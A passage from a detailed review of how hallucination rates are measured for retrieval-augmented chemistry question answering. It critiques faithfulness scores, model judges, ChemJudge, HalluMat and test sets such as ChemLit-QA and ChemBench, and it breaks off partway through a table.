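The faithfulness score needs no reference answer, which makes it popular for testing retrieval systems. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, introduced the usual version. A language model computes it in two steps:

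1. The model receives the question and the answer, and breaks each sentence of the answer into one or more short statements.
2. The model receives the retrieved passages and the list of statements. For each statement, it writes a brief explanation and then a yes-or-no verdict on whether the passages support it.

The score is

F = |V| / |S|

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number that the judge found supported.

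A judge might split the false aspirin sentence into two statements, one that aspirin is a white crystalline solid and one that gives its melting point. If the passage supports only the first, F is 1/2. If the judge lists "white" and "crystalline" separately, F is 2/3 for the same sentence.

F and the share of true claims can be equal even when they are based on different sets of claims. In the four-claim aspirin answer from the first section, both are 2/4, but only the claim about the carboxylic acid counts towards both.

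The two measures can also rank models differently. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (Ros, Pov and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 200 questions about telecommunications documents. The most faithful model scored 0.859 on faithfulness but 0.303 on factual correctness, which compares the answer's statements with an expert's answer. A less faithful model (0.780) had the best factual correctness (0.380). Poor retrieval explains much of the gap between the two scores, because the expected passage was among the first three in only 28.5% of cases and an answer can be faithful to the wrong passage. Factual correctness also falls when an answer omits something, so a score of 0.303 doesn't mean that 70% of the claims were false.

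Another tool, DeepEval, also measures "faithfulness", but it penalises only claims that contradict the passages, not claims that the passages don't mention. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports scores between 0.893 and 0.902 for answers generated with retrieved passages. Answers generated without passages scored 0.978, because there was nothing to contradict. By this definition, the four-claim aspirin answer would score 100%, since neither passage mentions the formula or rules out an amide.

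Es and colleagues tested how well the Ragas faithfulness score matches human judgement. Two people compared pairs of answers about 50 Wikipedia pages on recent events. ChatGPT had written one answer in each pair with the page's introduction in its prompt and the other without it. The score agreed with the human graders on which answer was more faithful in 95% of pairs, compared with 72% for the model's direct ratings from 0 to 10. This test was much easier than finding one wrong digit in a well-supported paragraph, because the events came after the model's training data ended and the answer without the page was probably mostly guesswork.

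In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two people scored 50 general-knowledge answers from 0 to 1. Their scores correlated at 0.96 with each other and 0.83 with Ragas. *ragR* (2026), which presents a version of the same metrics for the programming language R, also found general agreement with two human annotators, but larger discrepancies in identifying unsupported statements, which the score is meant to detect.

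The Ragas score also penalises abstention. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, hand-labelled 20 answers to questions that the supplied material only partly covered. Five contained no unsupported claim, but Ragas scored all 20 below 1. It counted advice, arithmetic on supplied figures and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported statements. A model that correctly converts 135 °C in a passage to 275 °F may likewise lose credit. Mohammadi concludes that the score is unsuitable where a model should withhold an answer, but doesn't consider this a flaw in Ragas, which measures whether an answer stays within its passages.

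### How far to trust a model judge

A chemist with a handbook will mark 185 °C as wrong even if the passage gives that value. But expert grading is slow, and a chemist who doesn't look up the value could easily miss a smaller change, such as to 136 °C. Some evaluations, including one of answers about polymers, rely on a single expert, and many others use a language model as the judge.

In *MSQA*, Cheung, Shen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o grade long answers to 1,757 graduate-level questions about materials science. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer, 150 words long on average, and marked it correct, mostly correct or incorrect. Mostly correct answers counted as correct. GPT-4o agreed with human graders in 77.38% of cases.

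The accuracy score depends heavily on counting "mostly correct" answers as right. Without retrieval, a small model called Phi-4-mini got 815 answers (46.39%) right, of which GPT-4o had marked 15 as correct and 800 as mostly correct. If only fully correct answers had counted, the accuracy would have been below 1%. An otherwise good paragraph with one wrong melting point could easily fall into this middle category and count as right.

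When Cheung and colleagues also tried a cheaper judge, GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4-mini's measured accuracy jumped to 92.26%. GPT-4o-mini tended to accept long or vague answers. It also accepted an answer that called Li₄SnS₄, a solid electrolyte, an anode material, an error that GPT-4o caught. A battery has both an anode and an electrolyte, so the false statement sounds as plausible as the true one.

Both of those judges are now well behind the best models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 newer and older judges and found almost no bias towards long answers. It did find that the usual way of validating a judge is too generous. Raw agreement, the share of cases in which judge and human give the same verdict, includes agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

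κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Raw agreement can overstate how well a judge detects errors. In Mohammadi's test, Ragas flagged all 20 answers and 15 contained an unsupported claim, so raw agreement was 75%. A judge could get the same 75% by flagging everything without reading the answers, so κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is zero. Across the 21 judges, raw agreement exceeded κ by 33 to 41 percentage points. Judges also moved by as many as 14 places in the ranking from one benchmark to another, so a good result on general questions is weak evidence that a judge can grade chemistry.

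Changing the judge can even determine whether two models appear to differ. Mohammadi had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 grade the same answers, which dealt with visas, university admissions and software. Haiku graded one model as handling 54% of the question parts correctly and the other 44%, while Sonnet's figures were 30% and 32%. Haiku was also one of the two models tested, and it scored itself higher than the other. Self-preference could explain some of that gap, but Haiku graded both models more leniently than Sonnet did.

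Most of the disagreement was over answers that overstated the source material. For example, the source said that most programmes require a score of 6.5, and the answer gave 6.5 as the requirement. A chemistry model makes the same error when it turns "yields of up to 90%" into "a yield of 90%". Such cases were hard for both the judges and Mohammadi, whose labels matched Sonnet's on only 22 of 30 parts. The study is a small pilot with one human labeller, so the change in the comparison matters more than the exact figures.

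There is less evidence from chemistry, but it points in a similar direction. In *ChemOrch* (2025), a project that generates chemistry training data, model judges agreed with people up to 99.75% of the time on yes-or-no property predictions, and their scores for open-ended answers had an average correlation of 0.796 with human scores. *ChemExplain* (2026) found very close agreement between chemistry experts and three recent model judges, but both groups were rating the quality of benchmark questions, not looking for errors in answers.

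### ChemJudge: ten points per question

*Game Theory Driven Multi-Agent Framework Mitigates Language Model Hallucination* (Liu, Bie and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChemJudge, a test for hallucinations in chemistry with 471 open-ended questions about theories, mechanisms and methods. Each answer starts with ten points. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, deducts one point for each hallucination, or all ten if the answer is irrelevant. Liu and colleagues calculate a hallucination rate from the deductions, presumably as a share of the 4,710 points available.

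A rate defined this way looks low even when errors are everywhere. Suppose every one of the 471 answers contains exactly one false claim. The deductions come to 471 points, and the rate is

471 / 4,710 = 10%

Someone who reads "10% hallucination rate" will probably imagine that nine answers in ten are clean, when in this case none of them is.

The rate also can't be converted into a number of bad answers. The best result Liu and colleagues report is 4.71%, or about 222 lost points. If each point was lost on a different answer, 47% of the answers would contain an error. If nearly all were lost on irrelevant answers, 23 answers would be affected.

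The judge's deductions do not refer to retrieved passages, and the scoring rules do not mention a reference answer. "Hallucination" here therefore means something close to a factual error, as judged from the grader's own knowledge of chemistry, which makes the expert review important. Doctoral researchers in inorganic, organic, physical and analytical chemistry reviewed the results blind, looked for hallucinations themselves and checked whether the judge's deductions were valid. Where they disagreed with Gemini, their verdict replaced the model's.

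Expert review makes the published rates more credible than a model judge's verdicts alone. However, Liu and colleagues don't report how many experts took part, how often they agreed with one another, or how often they overruled the judge. Anyone who runs ChemJudge without a panel of chemists therefore has no estimate of its error rate.

Scores also depend on how strict the graders are. As an example of a chemically accurate explanation, the paper gives an answer about the Diels–Alder reaction, in which two molecules join to form a ring. According to that answer, the molecules "form a new bond and break an existing one", but the reaction forms two new single bonds between them. One grader might deduct a point for this and another might read it as loose wording.

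#### The training method

Liu and colleagues used ChemJudge to evaluate OmniChem, a 7-billion-parameter chemistry model. They trained it with G-Frame, a system in which several language models with different roles produce and check training data.

The "team game" is a sequence of prompts in which one model plays a teacher who asks a question about a paper, another plays a student who answers it, and a third plays a supervisor who decides the final version. In the paper's example, the student's draft gives a reaction yield of 50%, the review step flags a conflict with a figure of 92%, and the student revises the answer. This process essentially checks the training data for faithfulness, since each question and answer comes with the text of an article.

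The "Bayesian game" is a controller that adjusts the process as it runs. In the paper's mathematics, the controller has a belief about the hidden state of the system and updates it after each observation:

new belief ∝ (probability of the observation given the state) × (previous belief)

The software's controller is a language model that receives the latest readings and proposes a setting. For example, when memory on the graphics processor is 92% full, the model cuts the number of simultaneous jobs from 16 to 8. The paper describes the Bayesian inference in this example as implicit in the prompt, so the game theory is more a description of the system than a calculation the system performs.

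Training had three stages. The first was further pretraining on text from about 500,000 chemistry papers and books. The second was fine-tuning on the synthetic data, which comprised 363,045 worked lines of reasoning and 199,589 question–answer pairs. In the third, adaptive training, the controller changed the learning rate or the data in response to ChemJudge-style scores. An ablation study switched the stages on and off:

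| Chemistry pretraining | Synthetic data | Adaptive training | ChemJudge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 21.68% |
| Yes | No | No | 30.17% |
| No | Yes | No | 19.26% |
| No | No | Yes | 57.09% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 24.31% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 32.48% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 31.30% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.71% |

The rate fell from 21.68% to 4.71%, or from about 2.2 lost points per answer to about 0.5. That is a 78.3% reduction, slightly less than the 79.46% the paper states.

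Five of the six partial versions did worse than the untrained model, but the full combination did far better than any of them. Liu and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, in which training on new material damages older abilities and the later stages repair them. The scoring rule probably also contributes. Several partial versions repeated themselves or couldn't follow the required format on a separate multiple-choice test. If they also rambled on ChemJudge, they would lose all ten points for irrelevance, and the "hallucination rate" would largely measure broken output.

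There are other reasons to be careful with the 4.71%. Training used ChemJudge-type scores, although from a different judge, DeepSeek-R1, so the model may have adapted to this kind of grading. The paper does not report answer lengths for the test, and a model that writes less has fewer chances to be wrong. On ChemBench, an outside benchmark of chemistry knowledge, accuracy rose only from 46.47% to 49.82%. The two tests measure different things, and a model can learn to avoid claims it would get wrong without learning much new chemistry. That would still help readers, but it is a smaller achievement than the drop in the ChemJudge rate suggests.

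### HalluMat: labels from similarity

Vangala, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *HalluMat*, created a dataset and a detector for hallucinations about materials. Llama 2, a model from 2023, answered 2,629 questions and 640 paraphrases of them. The researchers then compared each answer with a verified one by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and sorted the answers into three levels:

| Hallucination level | Answers |
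|---|---|
| Low | 57 |
| Medium | 872 |
| High | 2,346 |
| Total | 3,275 |

The paper reports 3,269 answers, but the label counts add up to 3,275. This difference is too small to affect the results.

The labels are a bigger problem. About 72% of the answers fall in the "high" group, but only because their embeddings were far from those of the verified answers. A correct answer could end up there because it is longer or emphasises something else, while one with a wrong digit could end up in the "low" group. Vangala and colleagues acknowledge that the framework relies mainly on similarity of text and meaning, and call for more specific criteria. For instance, an answer about making high-entropy alloys should be graded on whether it covers thermodynamics and synthesis techniques such as arc melting.

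Their detector works in stages:

1. It tests the answer without outside sources. It samples several answers and compares them, measures the uncertainty in the model's token probabilities, and looks for contradictions within the answer. Semantic entropy belongs to the same family of methods.
2. If the answer scores poorly, the detector searches sources such as Google Scholar and Wikipedia. A separate model then decides whether the retrieved text supports the answer, contradicts it or does neither.
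3. It builds a network of the individual statements, with links between those of similar meaning. Isolated statements count as signs of contradiction.
4. It combines the results into a reliability score. Above 0.7, the answer counts as factually correct; below 0.5, it counts as a hallucination; anything in between needs review.

The third stage is questionable. "Aspirin melts at 135 °C" and "Aspirin melts at 185 °C" contradict each other, but their embeddings are probably very similar, so the network would link them. "Aspirin melts at 135 °C" and "Chemists make aspirin from salicylic acid" are both true, but the link between them would be weaker.

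Vangala and colleagues report an accuracy of 82.2%, a precision of 71.2% and a recall of 62.03%. Judged against the dataset's labels, a detector that marked every answer as "high" would be right about 72% of the time. The precision and recall are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't explain how it calculated them across three levels. The labels are also based on similarity, so a detector that agrees with them predicts similarity, and nobody has shown how closely the labels match whether an answer is true.

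#### Better answers or changed labels?

According to the paper's abstract, the detector reduces hallucination rates by 30% compared with standard model output. The evaluation compares two sets of labels for the same answers, one from before the detector ran and one from after, and describes how answers moved between the low, medium and high groups. It includes no test in which Llama 2 writes new answers and someone grades them, so it does not show that users would receive better answers. In one stage the model revises its answer repeatedly, but only to see how much the answer changes.

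The 30% therefore most likely reflects changes to the labels rather than to the answers. If so, an answer with a wrong melting point still contains the error but is now in a different category. Moving answers out of the "high" group is an improvement if they didn't belong there, but checking this requires an independent standard, such as a chemist's verdict on each claim.

#### The paraphrase-consistency score

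Vangala and colleagues also measure whether hallucination levels change when the question is reworded. Their score for a group of paraphrases is the standard deviation of the hallucination scores:

PHCS = √[ (1/N) Σ (Hᵢ − H̄)² ]

Here N is the number of answers in the group, Hᵢ is the hallucination score of the i-th answer, and H̄ is the group's average score. A higher value means less consistency. Three groups share the paper's highest value, 1.09545.

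The printed formula doesn't seem to have produced this number. The paper gives no numerical coding for the levels, but if low, medium and high are 1, 2 and 3, a group of five answers coded 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 has an average of 1.8, and the squared differences from it add up to 4.8. Dividing by N − 1, which is 4, and taking the square root gives 1.095, the reported value. Dividing by N, as in the printed formula, gives 0.98. With codes from 1 to 3, the printed formula can never give a value above 1. The other values among the ten highest (0.894, 0.837 and 0.548) also fit groups of five with a divisor of 4.

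This mistake is minor if every group has five answers, because the ranking stays the same. But it suggests that the score records only jumps between three coarse levels. Like semantic entropy, the score also misses errors that repeat across answers. Five answers that all wrongly give 185 °C would get a perfect score of 0.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) found the same weakness more widely in *Rethinking Hallucinations*. The detection methods they tested mostly picked up inconsistency rather than incorrectness. They also found that stable average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. On a set of medical questions, changing the prompt format altered overall accuracy very little, but the models changed their answers to more than half of the questions.

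### What a comparable rate must state

Two hallucination rates are comparable only if they count the same unit, use the same reference and judge, and treat abstentions in the same way. The measures above differ on nearly all of these:

| Measure | Unit counted | Reference | Judge | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (Es and colleagues) | Statement | Retrieved passages | Language model | Can count as unsupported |
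| MSQA (Cheung and colleagues) | Whole answer | Written reference answer | GPT-4o | Counts as an error |
| ChemJudge (Liu and colleagues) | Error, up to ten points per answer | Graders' knowledge of chemistry | Gemini 3.1 Pro, then experts | Not stated |
| HalluMat (Vangala and colleagues) | Whole answer | Verified answer | Embedding similarity | Not stated |

The scoring unit alone can change the error rate several-fold. The four-claim aspirin answer contains two factual errors, the amide and the melting point. Its error rate is 50% when counted by claim and 100% when counted by answer. ChemJudge would deduct two points out of ten, for a rate of 20%.

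Abstentions can reverse a comparison. *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal as a hallucination, while Mohammadi counts it as correct when the material doesn't cover the question. Suppose model A answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. Model B answers only 50 of them, gets 10 wrong, and declines the rest because the evidence is insufficient. Depending on the rule, B is better than A, equally good or much worse:

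| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 20% | 10% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions answered | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong answers and abstentions as a share of all questions | 20% | 60% |

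## How is a retrieval failure told apart from a generation error?

If a system gives the wrong melting point for aspirin, the search may have missed the right passage, or the model may have misread it. A better search would help only in the first case. A developer can't tell which happened from the error rate alone, however carefully it is defined. To separate the two, evaluators record which evidence reached the model for each question. They can also change that evidence and see how the answers change.

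### Recall at k, by passage and by paper

Recall at k measures the search on its own. It is the share of questions whose expected passage is among the first k results. If the expected passage is among the first five results for 80 out of 100 questions, recall at 5 is 80%.

Recall can also be measured by paper, where a question counts as a success if any of the k passages comes from the right paper. This is easier to achieve, so recall by paper is never lower than recall by passage and can be much higher. For example, a paper might give aspirin's melting point in its experimental section, while the search returns only its introduction, on the history of the drug. That counts as a success by paper, even though the search missed the right passage and the model still doesn't have the melting point.

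Recall by passage requires a test set that links each question to a specific piece of text. Amiri and Bocklitz used ChemQuests, which has 952 questions from 151 papers on the chemistry preprint server ChemRxiv. GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers, and software matched them to their source paragraphs. The expected chunk depends on how the papers are split, so Amiri and Bocklitz derived a separate retrieval task for each way of splitting them. Recall at 5 is also a harder test with short chunks than with chunks four times as long, because five long chunks cover much more text.

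### Splitting the error rate

Once an evaluator knows which questions had their evidence retrieved, the overall error rate splits into two parts:

error rate = (share retrieved × error rate when retrieved) + (share missed × error rate when missed)

Here is an invented case with 100 questions:

| | Questions | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence retrieved | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Evidence missed | 20 | 6 | 30% |
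| All | 100 | 10 | 10% |

The formula gives 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 30% = 4% + 6% = 10%.

With a perfect search, all 100 questions would be in the first row. If the model still got 5% of them wrong, 5 wrong answers would remain, half the current number, and no further work on the search could remove them. Fixing the search would remove only five of the six errors in the second row, because at a 5% error rate the model would still get one of those 20 questions wrong even when given the evidence.

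The 5% might not hold for the 20 questions the search missed, since it may have missed them because they are harder. They may use an unusual name for a compound or need facts from several papers, and the model could struggle with them even when it has the right passages. The only way to find out is to give the model those passages.

Passing more passages to the model can also change both parts of the formula at once. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the right source turned up more often with a larger k, but answer quality peaked at a moderate k and then fell. The paper separately classifies cases where the text containing the answer doesn't reach the final prompt as packing failures. These are still retrieval failures, but an evaluator who checks only the search results would wrongly blame the model.

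The six wrong answers in the second row could also have been prevented if the model had declined to answer. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) uses a language model to sort wrong answers into types, and lists "abstention failure" as a type of generation error. A study that follows this classification could count some errors as generation errors that another study counts as retrieval failures.

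### Changing what the model receives

Four tests help to separate the causes. Each uses the same questions with different passages in the prompt:

| Passages in the prompt | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| None | What the model can answer from memory |
| Those the search found | How well the real system works |
| The known correct ones | Which errors would remain with perfect retrieval |
| Irrelevant ones | Whether the model abstains, uses its memory or treats them as evidence |

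*Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (2025) uses the score without passages as a lower bound for a retrieval system and the score with the correct passages as an upper bound. It also fixes the number of passages at the number in the correct set, so that a system can't score better just by supplying more text.

A real system can fall below that lower bound. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model answered 83.7% of questions correctly without passages, but its accuracy was about six percentage points lower with retrieved passages. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model answered the San Francisco 49ers from memory, but with retrieved passages it said it didn't have enough information. With irrelevant passages, it abstained in all 147 runs.

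The prompt largely explains this. The researchers instructed the model to answer only from the passages, and had to drop that instruction when there were none. The six-point loss therefore reflects different instructions as well as different evidence. Whether it is a loss depends on the application, since a chemist who wants every value to come from a paper may prefer an abstention to a correct value from memory.

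#### Correct passages in chemistry

*Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues, 2026) applies the tests with no passages and with correct passages to 1,188 chemistry questions. Each question requires one to four linked facts, taken from the introductions of different ChemRxiv papers. One example combines a fact from one paper, that carbon dioxide can be turned into formic acid, with a fact from another, that formic acid can replace toxic carbon monoxide in carbonylation reactions.

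| Model | No passages | Correct passages |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all models | 34% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 45% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking | 40% | 73% |

Supplying the correct passages nearly doubled average accuracy, but about a third of the answers were still wrong. The need to link several facts explains only part of these errors, since GPT-5 got 25% of single-fact questions wrong, compared with 32% of four-fact questions.

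Faulty questions may account for some of these errors. Chemists reviewed 120 of the questions and rated 10% as poor, mostly because more than one answer was valid. The judge, GPT-5-mini, checked only whether an answer matched the expected one, so a valid alternative would count as wrong. But the researchers also removed every question that all the models got wrong, which raised the scores. GPT-5 may also have received less text than the other models. Its prompts with passages averaged 689 tokens, compared with 1,617 for GPT-4o, although the two models' prompts without passages were almost equally long.

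Khodadad and colleagues also examined wrong answers to 50 of the harder questions. In 61% of them, the model used the passages but picked the wrong item, such as the wrong component of a mixture. In the other 39%, it gave an answer that didn't appear in the passages and probably came from memory. These shares come from difficult questions and models from 2025 or earlier, so they may not apply to current systems.

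*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) classified 2,588 failures by four small models that had received the correct passage. In at least 61% of each model's failures, the output had no meaningful overlap with the passage.

Other evidence suggests that the search can be the larger problem. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) tested three models on 50 questions under two conditions: either the prompt contained every article needed for the answer plus 20 irrelevant ones, or the system had to search 609 articles. All three models were more accurate with the guaranteed evidence, even when the search could return 100 results. The paper notes that the two conditions drew on different pools of documents, so the gap reflects the accuracy lost by having to search a large collection, not an advantage of long prompts. Together with the chemistry results, this suggests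 that neither retrieval nor generation is the main source of error in every system, and that developers need to test their own.

### Why an answer can be right after a miss

In the invented case, the model got 14 of the 20 questions right even though the search had missed the expected passage. Some of these answers may have come from memory, which can be checked with the test without passages. Others may have come from a different passage. Many papers give aspirin's melting point, but a test set may name only one as the source. If the search returns another paper with the same value, the result is scored as a miss in recall at k even though the model was given the correct value.

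Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, avoid this problem by asking whether the retrieved passages, whichever they are, together contain enough information for a definite answer. A language model judges this from the question and the passages, without a reference answer. The best model tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro, agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 test cases.

Evidence that is sufficient in this sense can still be false, because the definition requires only a plausible answer. The data sheet with the misprinted melting point for aspirin would count as sufficient.

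The leading models in the study answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the passages were insufficient. Memory doesn't fully explain this, because the models still got many answers right after the researchers removed questions they could answer without passages. Sometimes the passages contain part of the answer and the model supplies the rest, so the answer is correct but the passages don't fully support it. A passage might describe a compound's synthesis without naming the product, and a model that knows the reaction could identify it.

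Even the passages supplied with a test set may lack the information needed to answer its questions. On Musique, a benchmark of questions that require several linked facts, the model judge labeled the supplied passages insufficient for 55.4% of the sampled questions. A test that relies on such passages will count errors caused by missing evidence as generation errors.

### ChemLit-QA: a test set checked by chemists

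Chemistry test sets therefore need reliable links between questions, answers and evidence. *ChemLit-QA* (Wellawatte, Guo, Lederbauer et al., 2025) presents a dataset designed to provide these links, with more than 1,000 entries from ChemRxiv papers. GPT-4 Turbo generated questions, answers and supporting context from chunks of text, an automated process filtered them, and chemistry experts evaluated the results.

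According to the *ChemLit-QA* repository, the experts corrected the answers and the supporting sentences. They also assigned a difficulty level to each entry and corrected its reasoning type, such as causal, comparative or predictive. The questions themselves are the model's. Each entry includes:

- the original chunk of text
- the full sentences that support the answer
- the position of the most relevant sentences in the chunk
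- the six most similar chunks by cosine similarity

These fields are enough to run most of the tests described above. An evaluator can give a model the supporting sentences, the whole chunk or nothing. The six similar chunks can serve as distractors, which are more demanding than random text because they cover nearly the same subject, but the evaluator should first check that they don't also contain the answer.

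A companion set, ChemLit-QA-neg, contains negative data for testing whether a system can detect hallucinations. Another, ChemLit-QA-multi, has 742 questions that require several steps, though Khodadad and colleagues point out that the steps usually involve a single chemical entity, which makes them easier to connect.

The repository also gives scores from GPT-4o:

| What GPT-4o scored | Average |
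|---|---|
| Relevance of the answer to the question | 0.99 |
| Faithfulness of the answer to the context | 0.99 |
| Information in the answer that the context doesn't mention ("hallucination") | 0.0 |
| Faithfulness of the question to the context | 0.93 |

These numbers describe the dataset's own reference answers, not the output of a retrieval system, and experts had already corrected those answers against the context. They show that the answers are suitable for testing other systems, but they don't measure how often retrieval finds the right chunk or how often a model misuses it. "Hallucination" here means an unsupported claim, so a score of zero doesn't rule out a factual error copied from a preprint.

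GPT-4o is the same kind of model as the one that wrote the entries, so the chemists' corrections are a better reason to trust the dataset than GPT-4o's scores. The dataset's main contribution is to make controlled tests possible, but it doesn't show that retrieval reduces hallucination.

### Separate labels in a radiology study

A study from outside chemistry reports an error rate based on separate labels for the evidence and the answers. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on 104 multiple-choice questions. Their system searched Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site, for evidence on each option and compiled a report, which each model received with the question. A radiologist then judged whether the retrieved context was relevant, whether the model's answer was grounded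 in it, and whether the answer was correct.

The retrieved context was relevant for 48 of the 104 questions. On those, average accuracy rose from 68% without retrieval to 81% with it. Across all 104 questions, accuracy rose from 67% to 75%, which implies a rise from about 66% to 70% on the 56 questions without relevant context. Most of the improvement therefore came from the 48 questions where the search found relevant context.

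The study's counts also make it possible to split the error rate as in the invented case:

| | Wrong with relevant context | Wrong without it | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 25 models | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 16% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 56% | 61% | 59% |

If every question had relevant context and the figures in the first column stayed the same, the average error rate would fall only from 25% to 20%. GPT-5's would fall by nearly half, from 12% to 6%, while the smallest model would barely improve. Better retrieval therefore reduces errors most, proportionally, for a model that already uses its evidence well.

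The gap between the first two columns is probably smaller than the gap between having good evidence and having none. The radiologist counted context as relevant only if nothing in it was incorrect or off-topic, so some of the other 56 reports may have included useful facts. Models can also answer multiple-choice questions correctly by guessing.

Wind and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer despite relevant context, and report an average rate of 9.2%. That is a share of all 104 questions, including 56 that had no relevant context and so could not produce a hallucination under this definition. Among the other 48, the rate is about 20%. On a second set of 65 exam questions, the reported rate was again 9.2%, and they call the two results nearly identical. But 48 of those 65 questions had relevant context, so the rate among them was only about 12%, compared with about 20% in the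 first set.

The researchers also gave the retrieved reports to a radiologist, whose accuracy on the 104 questions rose from 51% to 68%. This tests the evidence without relying on a language model to read it. The radiologist answered the same questions twice, so familiarity may account for some of the gain.

### When better retrieval doesn't help

Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, tried to improve a system that answers questions about AI policy. The corpus had 947 laws, standards and other documents, split into 7,893 passages. They trained three versions of the retriever, the model that ranks passages, on labelled policy questions and compared them with the original:

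| Measure | Original retriever | Trained retrievers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.64 | 0.73 to 0.75 |
| Recall at 5 | 0.22 | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| Recall at 20 | 0.59 | 0.48 to 0.51 |
| Answer accuracy, same Mistral model | 0.605 | 0.580 |

Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, so it is 1 if a relevant passage always comes first. Recall at k has a slightly different meaning in this study, where questions could have several relevant passages. It is the share of those passages that appear in the first k results.

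The trained retrievers ranked relevant passages higher, but the answers did not improve. The same Mistral model scored 0.581 without any retrieval. With 300 questions, the gap between 0.605 and 0.580 could be due to chance, so the result is better interpreted as no improvement than as harm.

A simple explanation is that the trained retrievers found fewer of the relevant passages in the first 20, which are the ones the system passes to the model. Retrieval had improved on measures of the top of the list, but not on recall at 20, which covers everything the model received. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained retrievers, though, because the researchers labelled only passages that the original retriever had ranked in its top 50. A trained retriever would get no credit for finding a relevant passage outside that set.

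The error rate cannot be split into retrieval failures and generation errors, because Mathur and colleagues measured retrieval on 50 questions and answer accuracy on a different set of 300. The model also matters, since the Mistral model has only 7 billion parameters, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.777 without retrieval or web search.

Some of the 300 questions concerned documents that weren't in the corpus. One asked about the 2026 US defence authorisation act, and the search returned the acts from earlier years. The model sometimes presented the older provisions as those of 2026. For another question, it described other countries' policies as South Korea's. No change to the ranking could have retrieved the missing documents, so the right response was to abstain.

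Mathur and colleagues conclude that stronger retrieval sometimes led to more confident hallucinations when the relevant document was missing. They base this on individual examples and don't report a measure of confidence. The effect is plausible because a better search finds a closer match to the question, which is easier to mistake for the answer. In chemistry, for example, a search for a new copolymer might return data on an older one with almost the same name.

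## How much does retrieval improve answers across chemistry tasks?

Retrieval can only correct answers that a model would otherwise get wrong, so its benefit depends on how much the model already knows.

### How well models do from memory

*A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, 2025) introduced ChemBench, a set of 2,544 multiple-choice and 244 open-ended questions (2,788 in total) from university exams, exercise sheets and chemical databases. A partly correct answer counts as wrong.

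Without retrieval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 50% of the questions wrong, GPT-4o 53% and GPT-3.5 74% on an early leaderboard, LamaLab's *ChemBenchmark*. These error rates don't measure how often the models make false claims in written explanations, because a wrong multiple-choice answer may be only a bad guess.

Mirza and colleagues also had 19 chemists answer questions from a 236-question subset, and let them use web search and drawing software for some questions. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, scored almost twice as high as the best chemist. The questions covered all of chemistry and most of the chemists were doctoral students, so many of them were probably working outside their speciality.

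The models did worst on questions that depend on specific facts, such as the hazards of a compound. PaperQA2, an agent that searches the scientific literature, did not solve this problem. Mirza and colleagues think these facts are hard to find in papers, since the chemists looked them up in databases such as PubChem. If so, retrieval failed because of the choice of corpus.

Wrong answers would do less harm if models gave them low confidence ratings. To test whether they do, the researchers asked several models to rate their confidence in answering each question correctly, from 1 to 5. For most of the models, the share of right answers did not rise reliably with the rating. On seven questions about chemical safety, GPT-4 gave a 1 to the only question it got right and an average of 4 to the six it got wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings were better overall, but on questions about hazard pictograms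 they averaged 2.0 for right answers and 1.83 for wrong ones, too small a difference to be useful.

Those models are now old, and later results are less consistent. *A Cloud-based Multi-Agentic Workflow for Science* (2026) reports that a system of cooperating agents correctly answered 93% of ChemBench's general chemistry questions but only 59% of those on analytical chemistry. The system completed only 87% of the general questions, so these percentages seem to leave out the questions it failed to complete. If those count as failures, the figures are about 81% and 49%.

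*onepot-Bench 0* (2026) tests newer models, including Claude Fable 5. On a set of 800 questions, some of which ask for calculated properties such as molecular weight, Fable 5 with a fallback for refusals did best at high reasoning effort. Without the fallback, Fable 5 refused 38 questions at low effort and 75 at high effort. Mirza and colleagues attribute refusals in their own study to safety filters, so a refusal doesn't necessarily mean the model lacked the knowledge. Spectra remain difficult. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 41% and 49% on the NMR questions in *LabOPBench* (2026).

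### ChemRAG-Bench: the same questions with and without retrieval

The broadest controlled comparison in chemistry is ChemRAG-Bench, which Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Chemistry*. It has 1,932 questions from four existing datasets:

| Dataset | Questions | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Chem | 303 | General chemistry, multiple choice | Accuracy |
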